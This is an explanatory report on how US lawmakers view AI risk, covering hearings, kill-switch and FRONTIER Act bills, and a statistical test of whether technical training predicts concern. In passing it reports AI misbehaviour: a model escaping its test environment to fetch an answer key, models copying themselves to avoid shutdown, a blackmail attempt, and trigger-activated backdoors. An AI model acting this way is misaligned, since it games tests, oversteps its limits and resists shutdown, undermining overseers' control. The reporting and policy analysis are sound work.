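Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, doesn't fit neatly into this group. After a tour, she said that AI raised some of the same basic questions as nuclear weapons, including who should use them and "under what rules". Those questions are about control as much as competition. The tour may have shaped her thinking, while the other three statements give no hint of what shaped the speakers' views.

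Ritchie Torres, a New York Democrat who wasn't on the January list, gave the clearest argument for racing at the June 2025 hearing. He said the first country to reach superintelligence will probably be the superpower of the century and set the rules for everyone else, so the United States should pursue AI with the urgency of the Manhattan Project. If he is right about what the winner gains, and China will keep trying whatever happens, American restraint wouldn't prevent superintelligence and would only change who gets it. Bruce Westerman, an Arkansas Republican who trained as an engineer and a forester, accepts this argument with regret, and has said that humankind might have been better off without the discovery, "but the cat's out of the bag".

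The argument assumes that whoever builds superintelligence will control it. Beall told the committee there were two races. One was the familiar contest with China for wealth and military power. The other was a race to superintelligence, which he called "humanity against time" because people might lose control of what they built. If they did, reaching superintelligence first would give the United States no advantage.

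Speeding up may bring dangerous systems sooner without lengthening the American lead. At the hearing, Thomas Mahnken, who heads a defense think tank, described China as a fast follower that builds on other countries' inventions. The blogger thezvi points out in *Congress Asks Better Questions* that a fast follower will follow a faster leader too. This is a good objection to trying to win by speed alone, but not to keeping advanced chips and model weights out of Chinese hands, which could widen the gap.

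Members can also cite the race to argue for things they already wanted. Torres went on to say that China had added more than 400 gigawatts of electricity capacity in 2024, compared with just over 50 in the United States, and used this to attack a Republican plan to cut tax credits for clean energy.

### The China committee's hearing, June 2025

The House select committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party held the hearing on June 25, 2025. Its chairman, Michigan Republican John Moolenaar, opened by asking whether free or authoritarian nations would lead in AI, and most of the discussion was about that. But Clark testified that AI equivalent to "a country of geniuses in a data center" might be possible by late 2026 or early 2027, and several members asked what would happen if nobody could control it. The forecaster Peter Wildeford, quoted by thezvi, called it "the most AGI-serious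 Congressional discussion in history".

Raja Krishnamoorthi of Illinois, the committee's senior Democrat, counts as technically trained because he has an engineering degree. He defined AGI as AI that meets or exceeds human capabilities and can act without human intervention. After playing a film clip of what he called a "rogue AI army", he said he was working on an AGI Safety Act, which would require AGI to be aligned with human values and to obey the laws that apply to people. He added that no AI, American or Chinese, should be released "until we know it is safe".

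As thezvi objects, nobody knows how to ensure that AGI has human values or obeys the law. If Congress strictly enforced a requirement to do so, AGI would stay off the market until researchers solved the problem. That outcome is much closer to Sanders's position than Krishnamoorthi's talk of common sense suggests. Krishnamoorthi also supported racing China, and was introducing a bill with Moolenaar that day to stop federal agencies from using Chinese models.

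Jill Tokuda spent most of her five minutes on budget cuts and on whether AI companies should help pay for the disruption they cause. She then told Beall that his testimony made clear that superintelligence was "one of the largest existential threats" people faced. She asked about an AI acting independently of any government, and whether China or Russia might lose control of their own systems and affect the whole world even if American systems were safe. If that happened, winning the race would not be enough to make the country safe. She had run out of time, so she asked for written answers. The exchange suggests that Beall's testimony influenced her, but it is little evidence of a settled view.

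Nathaniel Moran began by asking what the country had to do to win. He explained that programmers no longer write each rule an AI system follows, and said that AI would soon do its own research and development, sometimes "in ways [...] that we can't control". He asked how the United States could benefit from this while keeping China from doing the same. Clark warned against letting a system that occasionally tries blackmail design its successor, Beall called self-building AI a "very clear red line", and Moran agreed.

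After this exchange, Moran continued to work on AI. By January 2026 he had called for investment in tools to understand and control it, noting that Trump's AI plan included them. On July 23, 2026, he and Ted Lieu, a California Democrat with a computer science degree, introduced a bill requiring developers of advanced AI to keep a way to shut their systems down, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). The hearing may have influenced him, but his interest probably began earlier, since he was already asking about automated research there. He told the witnesses that he was still learning how AI works "behind the scenes".

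Neal Dunn had read about Claude's blackmail attempt in Clark's newsletter and asked him, "Should I be worried, and if not, why not?" Clark said no, because companies study such behavior and publish what they find. Dunn then asked whether Chinese AI could behave normally for six months and then change. Clark said Anthropic's research had shown that a model could hide such behavior until a trigger word set it off, and that checking one model for it would take a team about a month. Dunn replied, "I am not sure I feel a lot better."

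Dusty Johnson sounded more alarmed than anyone, but his questions were mostly about the AI race. Beall had warned of a possible crisis if any nation developed superintelligence, especially a hostile one. Johnson recast this as a warning that losing the race could cause a global crisis, and concluded that "we have got to win". He asked whether it was risky to put data centers abroad and whether attention to safety would slow the country down. Clark compared safety to seat belts and airbags, which help to sell cars, while Mahnken said that too much emphasis on safety could "absolutely" slow the country down. Johnson agreed that safety mattered, but he seems to have worried mainly about losing the race.

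Clark had also met some of these members before. Dunn greeted him with "good to see you again", and Krishnamoorthi brought up an experiment Clark had described at an earlier meeting. Ashley Hinson, an Iowa Republican, asked how Anthropic handled possible conflicts of interest, noting that some of its staff had held influential roles in the Biden administration and at Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work. Her question was fair, since Anthropic sells AI and would benefit from some of the policies Clark recommended. The experiments he described could still be sound, and members without technical training have to rely on other people to tell them about such work.

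### The Oversight roundtable, April 2026

When a House Oversight subcommittee held its roundtable, Anthropic had recently limited access to a model called Mythos because of its apparent ability to break into major institutions' computer systems. The Associated Press reported that many members were openly anxious about this. The company's announcement probably explains some of the gloom, though not necessarily every member's question.

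Eli Crane, a former Navy SEAL, asked about humanity's destruction. Robert Atkinson, the founder of a technology think tank, replied, "I don't think it's going to kill us," but urged the government to fund AI safety research seriously because people needed to know much more about how the models work. It is unclear why Crane asked.

Dave Min's fear was closer to Murphy's. He expected people in districts across the country to feel AI's effects very soon, and his warning of a "revolution" was about what they might do if Congress failed to prepare. Maxwell Frost of Florida, the subcommittee's senior Democrat and the youngest member of Congress, hoped that AI would cure diseases and help the economy. His main worry was that Congress wouldn't pass sensible rules, and he imagined looking up ten years later to find that "the house is on fire". Ten years is much further off than Clark's forecast, and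 the phrase could mean anything from mass unemployment to extinction.

John McGuire, a Virginia Republican, worried that an AI system might stop the US military from using lethal force because it judged the action immoral. If the system had orders to allow the action, its refusal would also be a loss of control under Hawley and Blumenthal's definition.

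## What do the members who know the technology say about it?

Most members at these hearings relied on witnesses such as Clark and Beall to tell them how AI systems behave. Four House members are better able to judge this for themselves. Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat, is a physicist who programmed neural networks in the 1990s. Ted Lieu has a computer science degree, Don Beyer took up machine learning in his seventies, and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, has a master's degree in AI.

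The January survey listed Foster, Lieu and Beyer as worried about safety but left out Obernolte, although he is the only one of the four with a degree in AI itself. For years he joked about the fears the other three took seriously, but in July 2026 he introduced a bill that would let the government switch off a dangerous model.

### Foster and the evolution of deception

At 19, Foster started a stage lighting company with his brother, then earned a PhD in particle physics at Harvard. He spent 24 years at Fermilab, a national laboratory near Chicago, according to his office's *Science and Technology*. There he designed chips and, in the 1990s, programmed his first neural networks, which are programs that learn from examples by adjusting many internal numbers. Today's language models are far larger neural networks.

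Foster has become more alarmed about AI over time. When his office announced that he would lead a House panel on AI in finance (Office of Rep. Bill Foster, *Foster Named Chair of Artificial Intelligence Task Force*, 2019), he talked about identity security and how people get access to their money. The January survey quotes a later remark that he had become "much more worried" over the previous five years. In October 2024 he told the Barefoot Innovation Podcast (2024), a show about financial regulation, that he was "more and more of an AI alarmist".

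Foster said the progress he had seen in AI alarmed him. He had worked with neural networks decades earlier, so knowing how they work can't be the only reason for his alarm. He had used AI coding assistants for a couple of years and found their rate of improvement impressive, and people he respected were saying that AGI might be less than a year away. He thought it more likely than not that within a couple of years an AI would be able to write, test and deploy a better version of itself, which might then do the same. His training probably helped him see this progress, because someone who writes code can judge a coding assistant's work directly.

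Foster explains his worry by comparing AI training to evolution. Many of the survival strategies that living things have evolved are deceptive. Birds are less likely to eat a harmless fly if it has a wasp's stripes, for example. Foster thinks that AI algorithms also go through survival of the fittest, and that this pushes some of them toward deception. *Physicist Lawmaker*, Potomac Officers Club's summary of an interview he gave FedScoop around the time the House set up its AI Task Force, reports that he already saw behavior in language models that looked deceptive.

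The analogy with evolution describes training only loosely. In training, an algorithm calculates which small adjustments to the weights will raise the model's score, makes them, and repeats this an enormous number of times. These changes aren't random, as mutations are, and models don't breed or die during training. The important similarity is that training, like evolution, rewards results regardless of how they were achieved. Suppose human raters score a model's answers but don't have time to check its citations. If invented citations score as well as real ones and are easier to produce, the model will tend to learn to invent them. This can happen even if nobody intends it and the model has no wish to survive.

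Something closer to natural selection happens after training, when a company keeps the models that pass its tests and drops the others. If it has 100 candidate models, 20 of which deceive people, and its tests catch 15 of those 20, it is left with 85 models, five of them deceptive. The share of deceptive models has fallen from 20 percent to about 6 percent, but the tests can't detect the ones that remain, so repeating the tests wouldn't help.

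Foster's analogy is less convincing as a reason to think deception is inevitable. Nobody chooses what nature rewards, whereas developers choose what training rewards and can change it when they dislike the results. They are more like dog breeders, who have produced some very trustworthy animals. However, breeders can easily tell when a dog bites, while developers can only correct the behavior they can see. The analogy is therefore a good reason to expect some deception, but it gives no way to estimate how much. It also takes little technical knowledge to follow, and Neal Dunn's question about Chinese models that might turn bad later came from much the same worry.

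Foster's argument about testing owes more to his background. He told the podcast that regulators can tell whether a bank is likely to fail by looking at a couple of dozen numbers, because they understand the risks. An AI that only approves or rejects loans is also fairly easy to check, since an inspector can give it 20,000 made-up credit histories and see whether it discriminates. But the behavior of an AI that learns from experience may depend on everything that has happened to it, and there are too many possible histories to test them all. Foster compared this to raising a child perfectly and then sending the child to school, where they might pick up anything.

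The number of histories does grow very quickly. If an assistant could have any of ten kinds of experience each day, it would have 10<sup>20</sup> possible histories after 20 days, and testing a million of them every second would take about three million years. Testing is still useful without covering them all, and nobody tries every possible credit history either. If an AI passed 20,000 randomly chosen tests without a failure, an inspector could be 95 percent confident that it fails less than about once in 6,700 cases. But this works only if the tests resemble real use and the AI doesn't behave better when it suspects a test. Foster concluded that companies would have to answer for what their AI systems do, even though the law mostly doesn't punish parents for what their children do, but he admitted that he didn't know how to arrange this.

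Foster proposed a way to stop smugglers from taking advanced AI chips to China. Each chip would have to contact a trusted server when it started up. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometers in a millisecond, so a chip that gets a reply within one millisecond must be within about 150 kilometers of the server. A chip outside its permitted area would not start. Chips would also need licenses that had to be renewed periodically, which Foster pointed out would provide a kill switch. If an AI took over much of the internet, the authorities could stop renewing the licenses and the chips would shut down.

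The proposal is clever politics as well as clever engineering, because members who care only about China could vote for it, and members who fear loss of control would get an off switch. Foster has both concerns. He said he didn't want adversaries to have AGI because it would be superb at military logistics. But the switch wouldn't affect older chips or chips from manufacturers outside the scheme. It could also shut down hospitals and banks that used the same chips, so officials might hesitate to use it until it was too late.

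Despite his alarm, Foster still has other interests in AI. His list of useful things Congress could do began with a secure digital ID, which would let people prove online that they were not deepfakes. He also looked forward to free AI lawyers as good as any a billionaire could hire. On June 4, 2026, he told banking regulators that he didn't think the country was prepared for an "agentic AI bank run", according to the Office of Rep. Bill Foster's *In the News*. He presumably meant that customers' AI agents might all move their deposits at once, far faster than people could.

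### Lieu and the kill switch

Lieu, who studied at Stanford, says he is one of only three members of Congress with a computer science degree. He called for regulation early. In February 2023 he argued that one general agency would be more effective than separate rules for every use of AI, according to a Washington Post profile of Obernolte that the Press Herald carried that spring. He was also planning a bill to create a bipartisan commission on the subject. The January survey quotes him as saying that AI could "destroy the world, literally", and that in a few years it would be like a supersonic jet engine with a personality.

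By 2026 Lieu wanted more than a commission. On July 23, days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, he and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act (Politico, *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms*, 2026). In his August opinion piece, *AI is already too powerful*, Lieu (2026) writes that the model had decided the fastest way to pass its cybersecurity test was to find the answer key, so it got out, took tens of thousands of actions and fetched the key from Hugging Face's servers. In his account it meant no harm and was "just trying to finish its homework". He thinks this should scare people more, because it raises the question of what a model would do for someone who did mean harm.

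Lieu argues that an AI agent can pursue a goal without the common sense that limits what people will do for it. If he gives his son $4 for a gallon of milk that turns out to cost $5, his son comes home without milk rather than robbing a bank for the other dollar. His son knows many rules that nobody mentioned when sending him to the store. AI agents evidently know many of these rules too, or they would be useless. But they act so often that even rare lapses add up. An agent that broke an important unstated rule once in 10,000 actions would do so about three times in a job that took 30,000.

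About a year earlier, he had also used an agent himself to pitch an opinion piece to the Los Angeles Times, which published it. He set up a new email account for the agent because he couldn't predict what it would do with his real one. He wondered, half joking, whether it would think less of him for supporting the Cleveland Browns, or delete his messages because his support for Ukraine might attract Russian spies.

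A person doesn't need a computer science degree to follow the story about the milk or to support the bill. Lieu's degree may have made him curious enough to experiment, and he mentions it when he promotes the bill, but Moran supports the same bill and has no technical degree. He argues that "stewardship" means keeping the ability to control what we build.

The bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut down those systems, according to *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu. After consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a company to use that ability if a system posed a catastrophic risk. Officials would have to try restrictions first and could order a shutdown only if nothing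 milder would work. Companies would also have to report incidents and preserve the evidence. Violations could cost up to $20 million each, according to the Washington Examiner's *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled after hack by rogue model*.

Lieu responds to people who think the government already has enough power by saying that it has been improvising. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department issued an export control order that led to Anthropic's two most powerful models going offline. Officials thought the models' safeguards against catastrophic cyberattacks were too weak. So the government could already take a model off the market, but it had no defined threshold for doing so and no intermediate step. The argument is persuasive even for someone who distrusts the government, because a written procedure limits officials more than an improvised one.

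An off switch is useful only if someone knows when to use it. OpenAI could presumably have stopped its test at any time, but the models reached another company's servers before anyone intervened. For that kind of accident, the reporting rules might help more than the switch, because other companies could learn from the failure.

The switch also can't reach copies of a model on computers that the developer doesn't control. Anyone can download an open-weight model, and the company that released it can't turn off every copy. When Lieu called for the bill to pass in 2026, he was talking about closed-weight models, whose developers don't release the weights, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *'AI Kill Switch' bill needs to be passed this year* (2026). But a closed model might also escape. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk, said in support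 of the bill that models in controlled tests had tried to copy themselves to outside servers to avoid a shutdown. If one succeeded, turning off the original would not stop the copy. Connor Leahy of ControlAI also backed the bill, but said that the risk of extinction from superintelligence would require more work.

Lieu has also tried to change how the House handles AI. He privately pitched a select committee on AI to Democratic leaders, according to *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026).

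### Beyer's one in a thousand

Some people in the industry tell Beyer that AGI is far away, or that "we can always unplug it". He says he doesn't want reassurance from people who don't take the risk seriously. He was already studying for his master's in spring 2023, at age 72.

Beyer's main argument for acting is that thoughtful people worry AI could end humanity. As long as they do, he says, "I don't think we can afford to ignore that." His example is Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks. Beyer adds that "one in a 1000 happens", so even a chance that small would be too much to ignore. This argument has little to do with his coursework.

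The arithmetic supports him if the number is right. About eight billion people are alive, so a one in a thousand chance of extinction means eight million expected deaths, roughly the population of New York City. A policy that reduced the risk by a tenth would save 800,000 lives on average. Even counting only Americans, it would save about 34,000. These figures leave out the people who would never be born, a loss that many people consider the worst part of extinction.

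Beyer doesn't say whether the chance is one in a thousand in total or every year. The difference matters because a yearly risk of that size would add up to almost 5 percent over 50 years.

But nobody knows whether Beyer's number is right. He chose it as an illustration, and there is no record of past superintelligences from which to calculate a better one. If the true chance is one in a billion, the expected number of deaths falls from eight million to eight, and Congress has more urgent things to do. One senior Democrat, who spoke to Solender anonymously, thought that the researcher whose resignation drew attention in September 2026 was wrong. The lawmaker said that people who make "extreme predictions like that" usually damage their own credibility.

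But disagreement about the probability doesn't make it small. Suppose the worried experts put the risk of extinction at 1 percent, and a member thinks there is only a one in ten chance that they are right. The member's own estimate should then be at least one in a thousand, which is Beyer's number, even if the other experts think there is no risk at all. For a much lower estimate, the member would have to be almost certain that the worried experts were wrong. The anonymous Democrat seems fairly confident of that, but an extreme prediction can still have a one in ten chance of being right.

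Taken too far, this reasoning would force Congress to respond to every scientist with a theory about the end of the world. Beyer avoids that by requiring the people who worry to be "really thoughtful", so his approach depends on how he decides who qualifies. Studying machine learning may help him decide, because a member who knows roughly how a neural network learns is more likely to notice when an expert is bluffing. Still, he is mostly deferring to people who know more than he does, which someone without a technical degree can also do. Debbie Wasserman Schultz, a Florida Democrat who studied political science, has said that people who helped create AI call it an existential threat and that "we might want to listen."

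The argument also doesn't show what Congress should do. A rule that slowed down careful companies and left careless ones alone might increase the danger, in which case the same arithmetic would be a reason to oppose it. Beyer concludes only that Congress can't ignore the risk, and his premises don't support much more than that.

He has become more certain that Congress should act. In spring 2023 he and his staff were still trying to figure out what a law might look like, and he said Obernolte would be one of the first people he consulted. In September 2026 he led a letter, also signed by Obernolte and Lieu, that demanded immediate legislation.

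### Obernolte and the evil robots

Obernolte learned to program as a boy, when his father brought home an Apple II and a book about the BASIC programming language. He took a degree in engineering and applied science at the California Institute of Technology in 1992, then studied AI at the University of California, Los Angeles, including how computers process language and images. He gave up a doctorate to run a company after one of his video games became a hit. (The Press Herald's profile says it was a football game, and a later one says it was tennis.)

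By spring 2023, he had said many times that the biggest risk from AI was not "an army of evil robots with red laser eyes" taking over the world. He was more concerned about data privacy, competition between companies and AI's power to influence what people do. He thought AI was uncannily good at getting around privacy protections and predicting behavior. He opposed a pause in development and expected the benefits to outweigh the harms.

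This order of priorities was defensible in 2023. Companies were already collecting people's data, and a House committee had passed a privacy bill a few months earlier with support from both parties. Nobody had a comparable plan for stopping superintelligence. Obernolte argued that you can't write protective rules "if you don't understand what you're trying to protect against". That is a better reply to Beyer than disputing the probability, because even a member who accepts the one-in-a-thousand probability has to know what a law should require.

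His argument about the technology itself was weaker. He compared language models to parrots, which can repeat impressive sentences without understanding them, and said of ChatGPT, "There is no there, there." Many experts used the same comparison. But a system can be dangerous without understanding anything in the sense philosophers debate. A model that can predict what an expert hacker would type next can break into a company if its developer lets it type the commands. Lieu's account of the Hugging Face incident doesn't depend on whether the models understood what they were doing.

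Obernolte and Lieu both knew how these systems worked, so their disagreement was probably not about computer science. Obernolte acknowledged that some companies were trying to build programs smarter than people, and said this was something "we're going to struggle with". He didn't rule out AGI, but he thought ChatGPT was nowhere near it and that Congress had more immediate problems.

A year later he was still optimistic. He told the Orange County Register that AI would change the world more than the internet had and would create "a rising wave of prosperity", according to Orange County Coast's *Rep. Jay Obernolte is driving the AI conversation in Congress*. He considered worries about jobs and disinformation valid, but said regulators were not very worried about robots taking over the world. He criticized the European Union's AI law for adding rules that did little to prevent harm and got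 in the way of new companies. But he still wanted a federal framework, and he had asked Kevin McCarthy, then the Speaker, to set up the group that became the AI Task Force.

Foster was pleased that Obernolte was leading it, and told FedScoop that Obernolte had the technical knowledge to educate the House. He also liked to repeat Obernolte's description of many AI reports as little more than "a cluster of buzzwords flying in tight formation".

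### The Great American AI Act and the FRONTIER Act

In early June 2026, Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. The 269-page draft covered the workforce, cybersecurity and research as well as the most advanced models. It would have given developers 15 days to report serious safety incidents and protected employees who reported problems. Axios' *AI+ Government* noted that the draft would override some state laws, and that the White House was skeptical of strict requirements for companies.

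Seven weeks later, on the day Lieu and Moran introduced their bill, Obernolte and Trahan introduced a shorter one with four cosponsors from both parties. The Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting (FRONTIER) Act kept the parts about advanced models and made several of them stricter.

Any company that trained a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations would have to publish information about it and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Larger developers would also have to publish a safety plan and pay for an independent audit every year. The largest, probably about five companies, would need a licensed outside organization to keep assessing them.

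Some incidents would count even if nobody got hurt, including unauthorized access to a model's weights. A model deceiving its own developer to get around controls would also count, unless this happened in a test designed to provoke it. So would loss of control of a model, which would probably include an escape from a test environment like the one in July. A company could not keep such an escape secret just because it caught the model in time.

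The bill would also let the Secretary of Commerce restrict or suspend a model's development, release or use inside the company after finding in writing that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill defines catastrophic risk as at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. An order would last 45 days at first and 90 days once final, and the secretary could renew it only with a new finding. Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day, and doing so willfully would be a crime.

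The FRONTIER Act's coverage of internal use is a real strength, because a company's most capable model is often one it hasn't released, and Hawley and Blumenthal's ban would not reach such a model. But the act provides no money and gives the Commerce Department no power to demand documents or testimony, so investigators would depend on what companies chose to tell them. Only the outside organizations that assess the largest companies would have to refer a danger to the secretary, who would not have to act on it. The act also drops the protections for employees, so someone who reported a dangerous model could lose their job for it.

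The FRONTIER Act also conflicts with Lieu's bill. The act would make the Commerce Department's procedure the only way for anyone in the federal government, including the president, to restrict an advanced model because of catastrophic risk. Lieu and Moran would give that power to the Secretary of Homeland Security. If Congress wants to pass both bills, it will have to choose which department gets the power.

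It is unclear whether Obernolte changed his mind about the danger or only about the need for a federal rule. He had wanted Congress to set the rules since at least 2023, when he said that lawmakers should keep updating them and leave agencies to "fill in the details". The spread of state laws gave him another reason to act. The FRONTIER Act would replace parts of existing laws in California, New York and Illinois, though it would override much less than the June draft. A member who cared only about giving companies one set of rules could have supported much of the bill.

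That doesn't explain the kill switch, which the sponsors added after the June draft, or the rules about models that deceive their developers or escape their control. Those rules would be odd if models were only parrots. Trahan may have insisted on some of these provisions, so they don't prove what Obernolte thinks. But he also signed the September letter, which described the recent incidents as "warning shots", according to Common Dreams' *'We Cannot Wait for Disaster to Strike'*.

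He probably came to think AI was more dangerous, especially in cyberattacks. He had already named cybercrime as a concern in 2023, and according to Tech Policy Press' *OSTP Director Kratsios Testifies on Trump AI Action Plan*, he later told a hearing that cyberattacks using AI were a growing threat that required "constant vigilance". In July, OpenAI's models showed that AI could carry out such an attack without being told to. By his own standard from 2023, Congress now understood something it needed to protect against. None of this shows that he expects superintelligence soon or fears extinction. A bill that defines catastrophe as 50 deaths or serious injuries is useful to people who fear far worse, but a member can support it without sharing that fear.

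### Engineers with other priorities

Engineers in Congress don't share one view of AI either. Raja Krishnamoorthi is cautious about it, while Bruce Westerman wants to win the race. Two other engineers, Senator Mark Kelly of Arizona and Representative Thomas Massie of Kentucky, were not on the January list. Massie, a Republican, has degrees in electrical and mechanical engineering from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, so he has the technical background to follow Foster's arguments.

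In July 2024 Kelly, a Democrat and former astronaut, and Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, introduced a bill to teach consumers about AI. Wagstaff (2026) describes its plan for a national strategy and a public campaign in several languages, which would explain what AI can and can't do, how to protect personal data and how to avoid deception. The examples include personal finance and health care recommendations. The bill treats AI as a product that people need to use sensibly, but Rounds has also warned that criminals could use AI to create new pandemics.

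Eric Burlison sounds more like Obernolte did in 2024 than like Foster. At the April 2026 roundtable, he likened factory software to *Star Trek*, and according to AP, he opened the discussion by praising the AI industry.

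## Does technical training predict concern in Congress?

The January survey's claim that "those who know the technology fear it" rests on three people. Roe noticed that Foster, Lieu and Beyer, who were among the members strongest on AI safety, all had some kind of technical background. But checking the education of only the worried members can't show whether technical training is associated with worry. The claim would look plausible if Congress had four technically trained members and these three were worried, but it would be wrong if there were forty and the other 37 were not. Even a high rate of worry among trained members would mean little if other members worried just as much.

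Testing the claim therefore takes a count of all the trained members, worried or not, and the same count for everyone else.

### How many members are technically trained?

The number of members with technical training ranges from three to about two dozen, depending on the definition. Lieu counts three members with a computer science degree, as did TIME in 2023. The Congressional Research Service's *Membership of the 119th Congress* (2025), which uses members' declared occupations, lists two physicists and ten engineers. It also lists five software company executives, a video game developer, a computer systems analyst and a software engineer, though some of these may be the same people listed twice. Keeney (2025), in *Blueprint for Success in Congress*, counted nine professional engineers, up from four two decades earlier.

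The U.S. House of Representatives Library's *Engineers in the United States House of Representatives* (2025) lists 21 House members with engineering degrees. Fourteen are Republicans, including House Majority Leader Steve Scalise of Louisiana, and seven are Democrats. Only nine House members declare engineering as an occupation, so at least 12 of the 21 with engineering degrees do not.

| Definition | Members | Chambers |
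|---|---|---|
| Computer science degree | 3 | Both |
| Engineer by profession (Keeney) | 9 | Both |
| Engineer or physicist by occupation (Congressional Research Service) | 12 | Both |
| Engineering degree (House Library) | 21 | House only |
| Degree in engineering, computer science or physics | at least 23 | House only |

The last row adds Foster, for physics, and Lieu, for computer science, to the 21, who already include Obernolte because of his engineering degree. These 23 members are about 5 percent of the House, and roughly six times as many members have law degrees. Beyer isn't counted because he was still studying for his master's in March 2026.

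The broad definition includes degrees such as mechanical or industrial engineering from the 1980s, which teach nothing about how a language model learns, so most of the 23 may know no more about AI than a well-read lawyer does. The narrow definition (AI, computer science or physics) is closer to what Roe meant by knowing the technology, but it covers so few people that almost any pattern among them could be due to chance. Neither problem can be fixed, so it is best to try both definitions.

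The comparisons below are this reference's own calculations. They cover only the House, because the Library doesn't list senators. The House Press Gallery's *Party Breakdown* shows 433 sitting members in 2026, which leaves 410 without a known technical degree. The Library's list dates from July 2025, so anyone with such a degree who has since won a special election counts here as untrained. One engineer, Kevin Hern of Oklahoma, left the House for the Senate on November 30, 2026, according to CBS News' *Kevin Hern sworn in early as Oklahoma's newest senator*, but he was still a House member on the relevant dates.

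### Training and the January list

Fourteen of the 21 members Roe named sit in the House, and five of those 14 have technical training: Foster, Lieu, Krishnamoorthi, Burlison and Westerman. Roe named 22 percent of the House's trained members (5 of 23) and 2 percent of the others (9 of 410). If 14 House members were picked at random, five or more would be trained about once in 2,500 draws.

But members got onto that list by expecting AGI, whether or not they feared it. Of the five with technical training, Roe marked three as worried about safety (Foster, Lieu and Krishnamoorthi) and two as focused on the race with China (Burlison and Westerman). Of the nine without it, five were worried (Beyer, Moran, Sherman, Tokuda and Wasserman Schultz), three were focused on China, and Dan Crenshaw was a "maybe". The worried shares, 60 percent and 56 percent, are nearly the same. A group of 14 could only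 reveal a very large difference, so training might still matter somewhat, but the survey gives no sign that it separates members who fear AGI from those who only expect it.

Party predicts concern better than technical training does. The three technically trained members who are worried are all Democrats, and the two who focus on China are both Republicans. Perhaps a technical education makes members notice AI, and their politics then determine what they worry about. Five people are far too few to establish that, and Obernolte's support for a kill switch doesn't fit it very well.

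Roe's claim gets its strongest support when we count only worry across the whole House and ignore what members expect. Three of the 23 trained members (13 percent) were on record as worried about safety, compared with five of the other 410 (1.2 percent), a ratio of about 11. If training and worry were unrelated, three or more of the eight worried members would be trained only about six times in 1,000.

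Foster and Lieu are two of the three worried members with technical training, but their cases suggested the claim in the first place, so a fair test has to leave them out. Without them, one of 21 trained members was worried, compared with the same five of 410 untrained members. A difference at least that large would occur by chance about a quarter of the time.

Dropping them is harsh, because they are both trained and worried. Without them, 21 engineers remain, of whom 20 weren't on record as worried. Of those 20, Burlison and Westerman were thinking about China, and the other 18, including Obernolte, have no label in the survey.

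### The AI Safety and Innovation Caucus

A newer test became possible on November 19, 2026, when George Whitesides (a California Democrat), Moran and Beyer launched the House AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. The three co-chair it, and 26 colleagues joined as founding members. *Reps. Whitesides, Moran, and Beyer Launch First Congressional Caucus Focused on AI* (Office of Rep. George Whitesides, 2026) lists loss of control over advanced systems among the dangers that prompted the caucus. The caucus plans to write and endorse bills, have experts brief members after serious AI incidents, and give members whose committees don't handle AI a way to contribute.

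A roster avoids the need to interpret remarks, because every House member is either on it or not. But members join for different reasons. According to Rep. Min's office, Yassamin Ansari, an Arizona Democrat and founding member, had told the April roundtable that she was concerned about the use of AI in the war with Iran, its energy use and its possible effects on the climate. Ritchie Torres, who wanted a Manhattan Project for superintelligence, also joined.

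Even so, the roster seems to measure something close to concern. Five of the eight House members whom Roe had marked as worried about safety joined, but none of the five marked as focused on China did.

Four of the 29 are technically trained: Foster, Lieu, Obernolte and Pat Harrigan, a North Carolina Republican with an engineering degree.

| | Joined the caucus | Did not join | Share who joined |
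|---|---|---|---|
| Technically trained | 4 | 19 | 17% |
| Everyone else | 25 | 385 | 6% |

Members with technical training were nearly three times as likely to join. Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small tables like this one, measures how often chance alone would produce a gap at least this large. If 29 of the 433 members were picked at random, the group would include one or two of the 23 trained members on average. It would include four or more, as the actual group did, about 6 percent of the time. Researchers usually look for a figure below 5 percent, so the pattern is suggestive but could well be luck.

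The result also isn't solid, because it depends on which individuals joined and whether Beyer counts as trained. If an untrained member had joined instead of Harrigan, the figure would be 19 percent, too high to suggest a pattern. If Krishnamoorthi, who is worried but didn't join, had replaced one of the untrained founders, it would be a little over 1 percent. Counting Beyer as trained brings it to just under 2 percent.

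The hat comparison is also flawed because members don't join independently. Founders invite people they know. Three of the 29 are Republicans from Utah, which has only four House seats, and it is hard to believe they decided separately. Joining in groups makes lopsided rosters more likely, so the true figure is probably higher than 6 percent.

#### Trying the narrow definition

Foster, Lieu and Obernolte all have degrees in physics, computer science or AI, and all three joined. The House may have two more members with such degrees, because the Congressional Research Service lists a second physicist and TIME's count is consistent with a third computer science graduate. If both are in the House and neither joined, then 60 percent of the narrow group joined (3 of 5), compared with 6 percent of everyone else (26 of 428). Five House members picked at random would include three or more who joined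 only about once in 400 draws.

These three members are weak evidence for the claim. Foster and Lieu suggested it, so only Obernolte is new evidence. His case is interesting because he spent years on the other side of the argument, but it is only one case. The September letter to House leaders adds no new examples, because the only technically trained members among the ten signers FedScoop lists are Lieu and Obernolte.

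Congress has enough engineers, however, for a useful comparison. Excluding Foster and Lieu, two of the other 21 trained members joined, or about 10 percent, compared with 6 percent of the untrained. Chance alone would produce a result at least this high 38 percent of the time. An engineering degree alone therefore seems to make little difference, or at least too little to detect in a group this size. If technical knowledge matters, it is probably knowledge of computing, and too few members of Congress have that to test the idea properly.

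### Party and district

Party differences make the link between technical training and joining look weaker than it is. Democrats were much more likely to join (21 of the 29 founders are Democrats and eight are Republicans), but most of the trained members are Republicans.

| | Trained members who joined | Others who joined |
|---|---|---|
| Republicans | 2 of 14 (14%) | 6 of 204 (3%) |
| Democrats | 2 of 9 (22%) | 19 of 205 (9%) |

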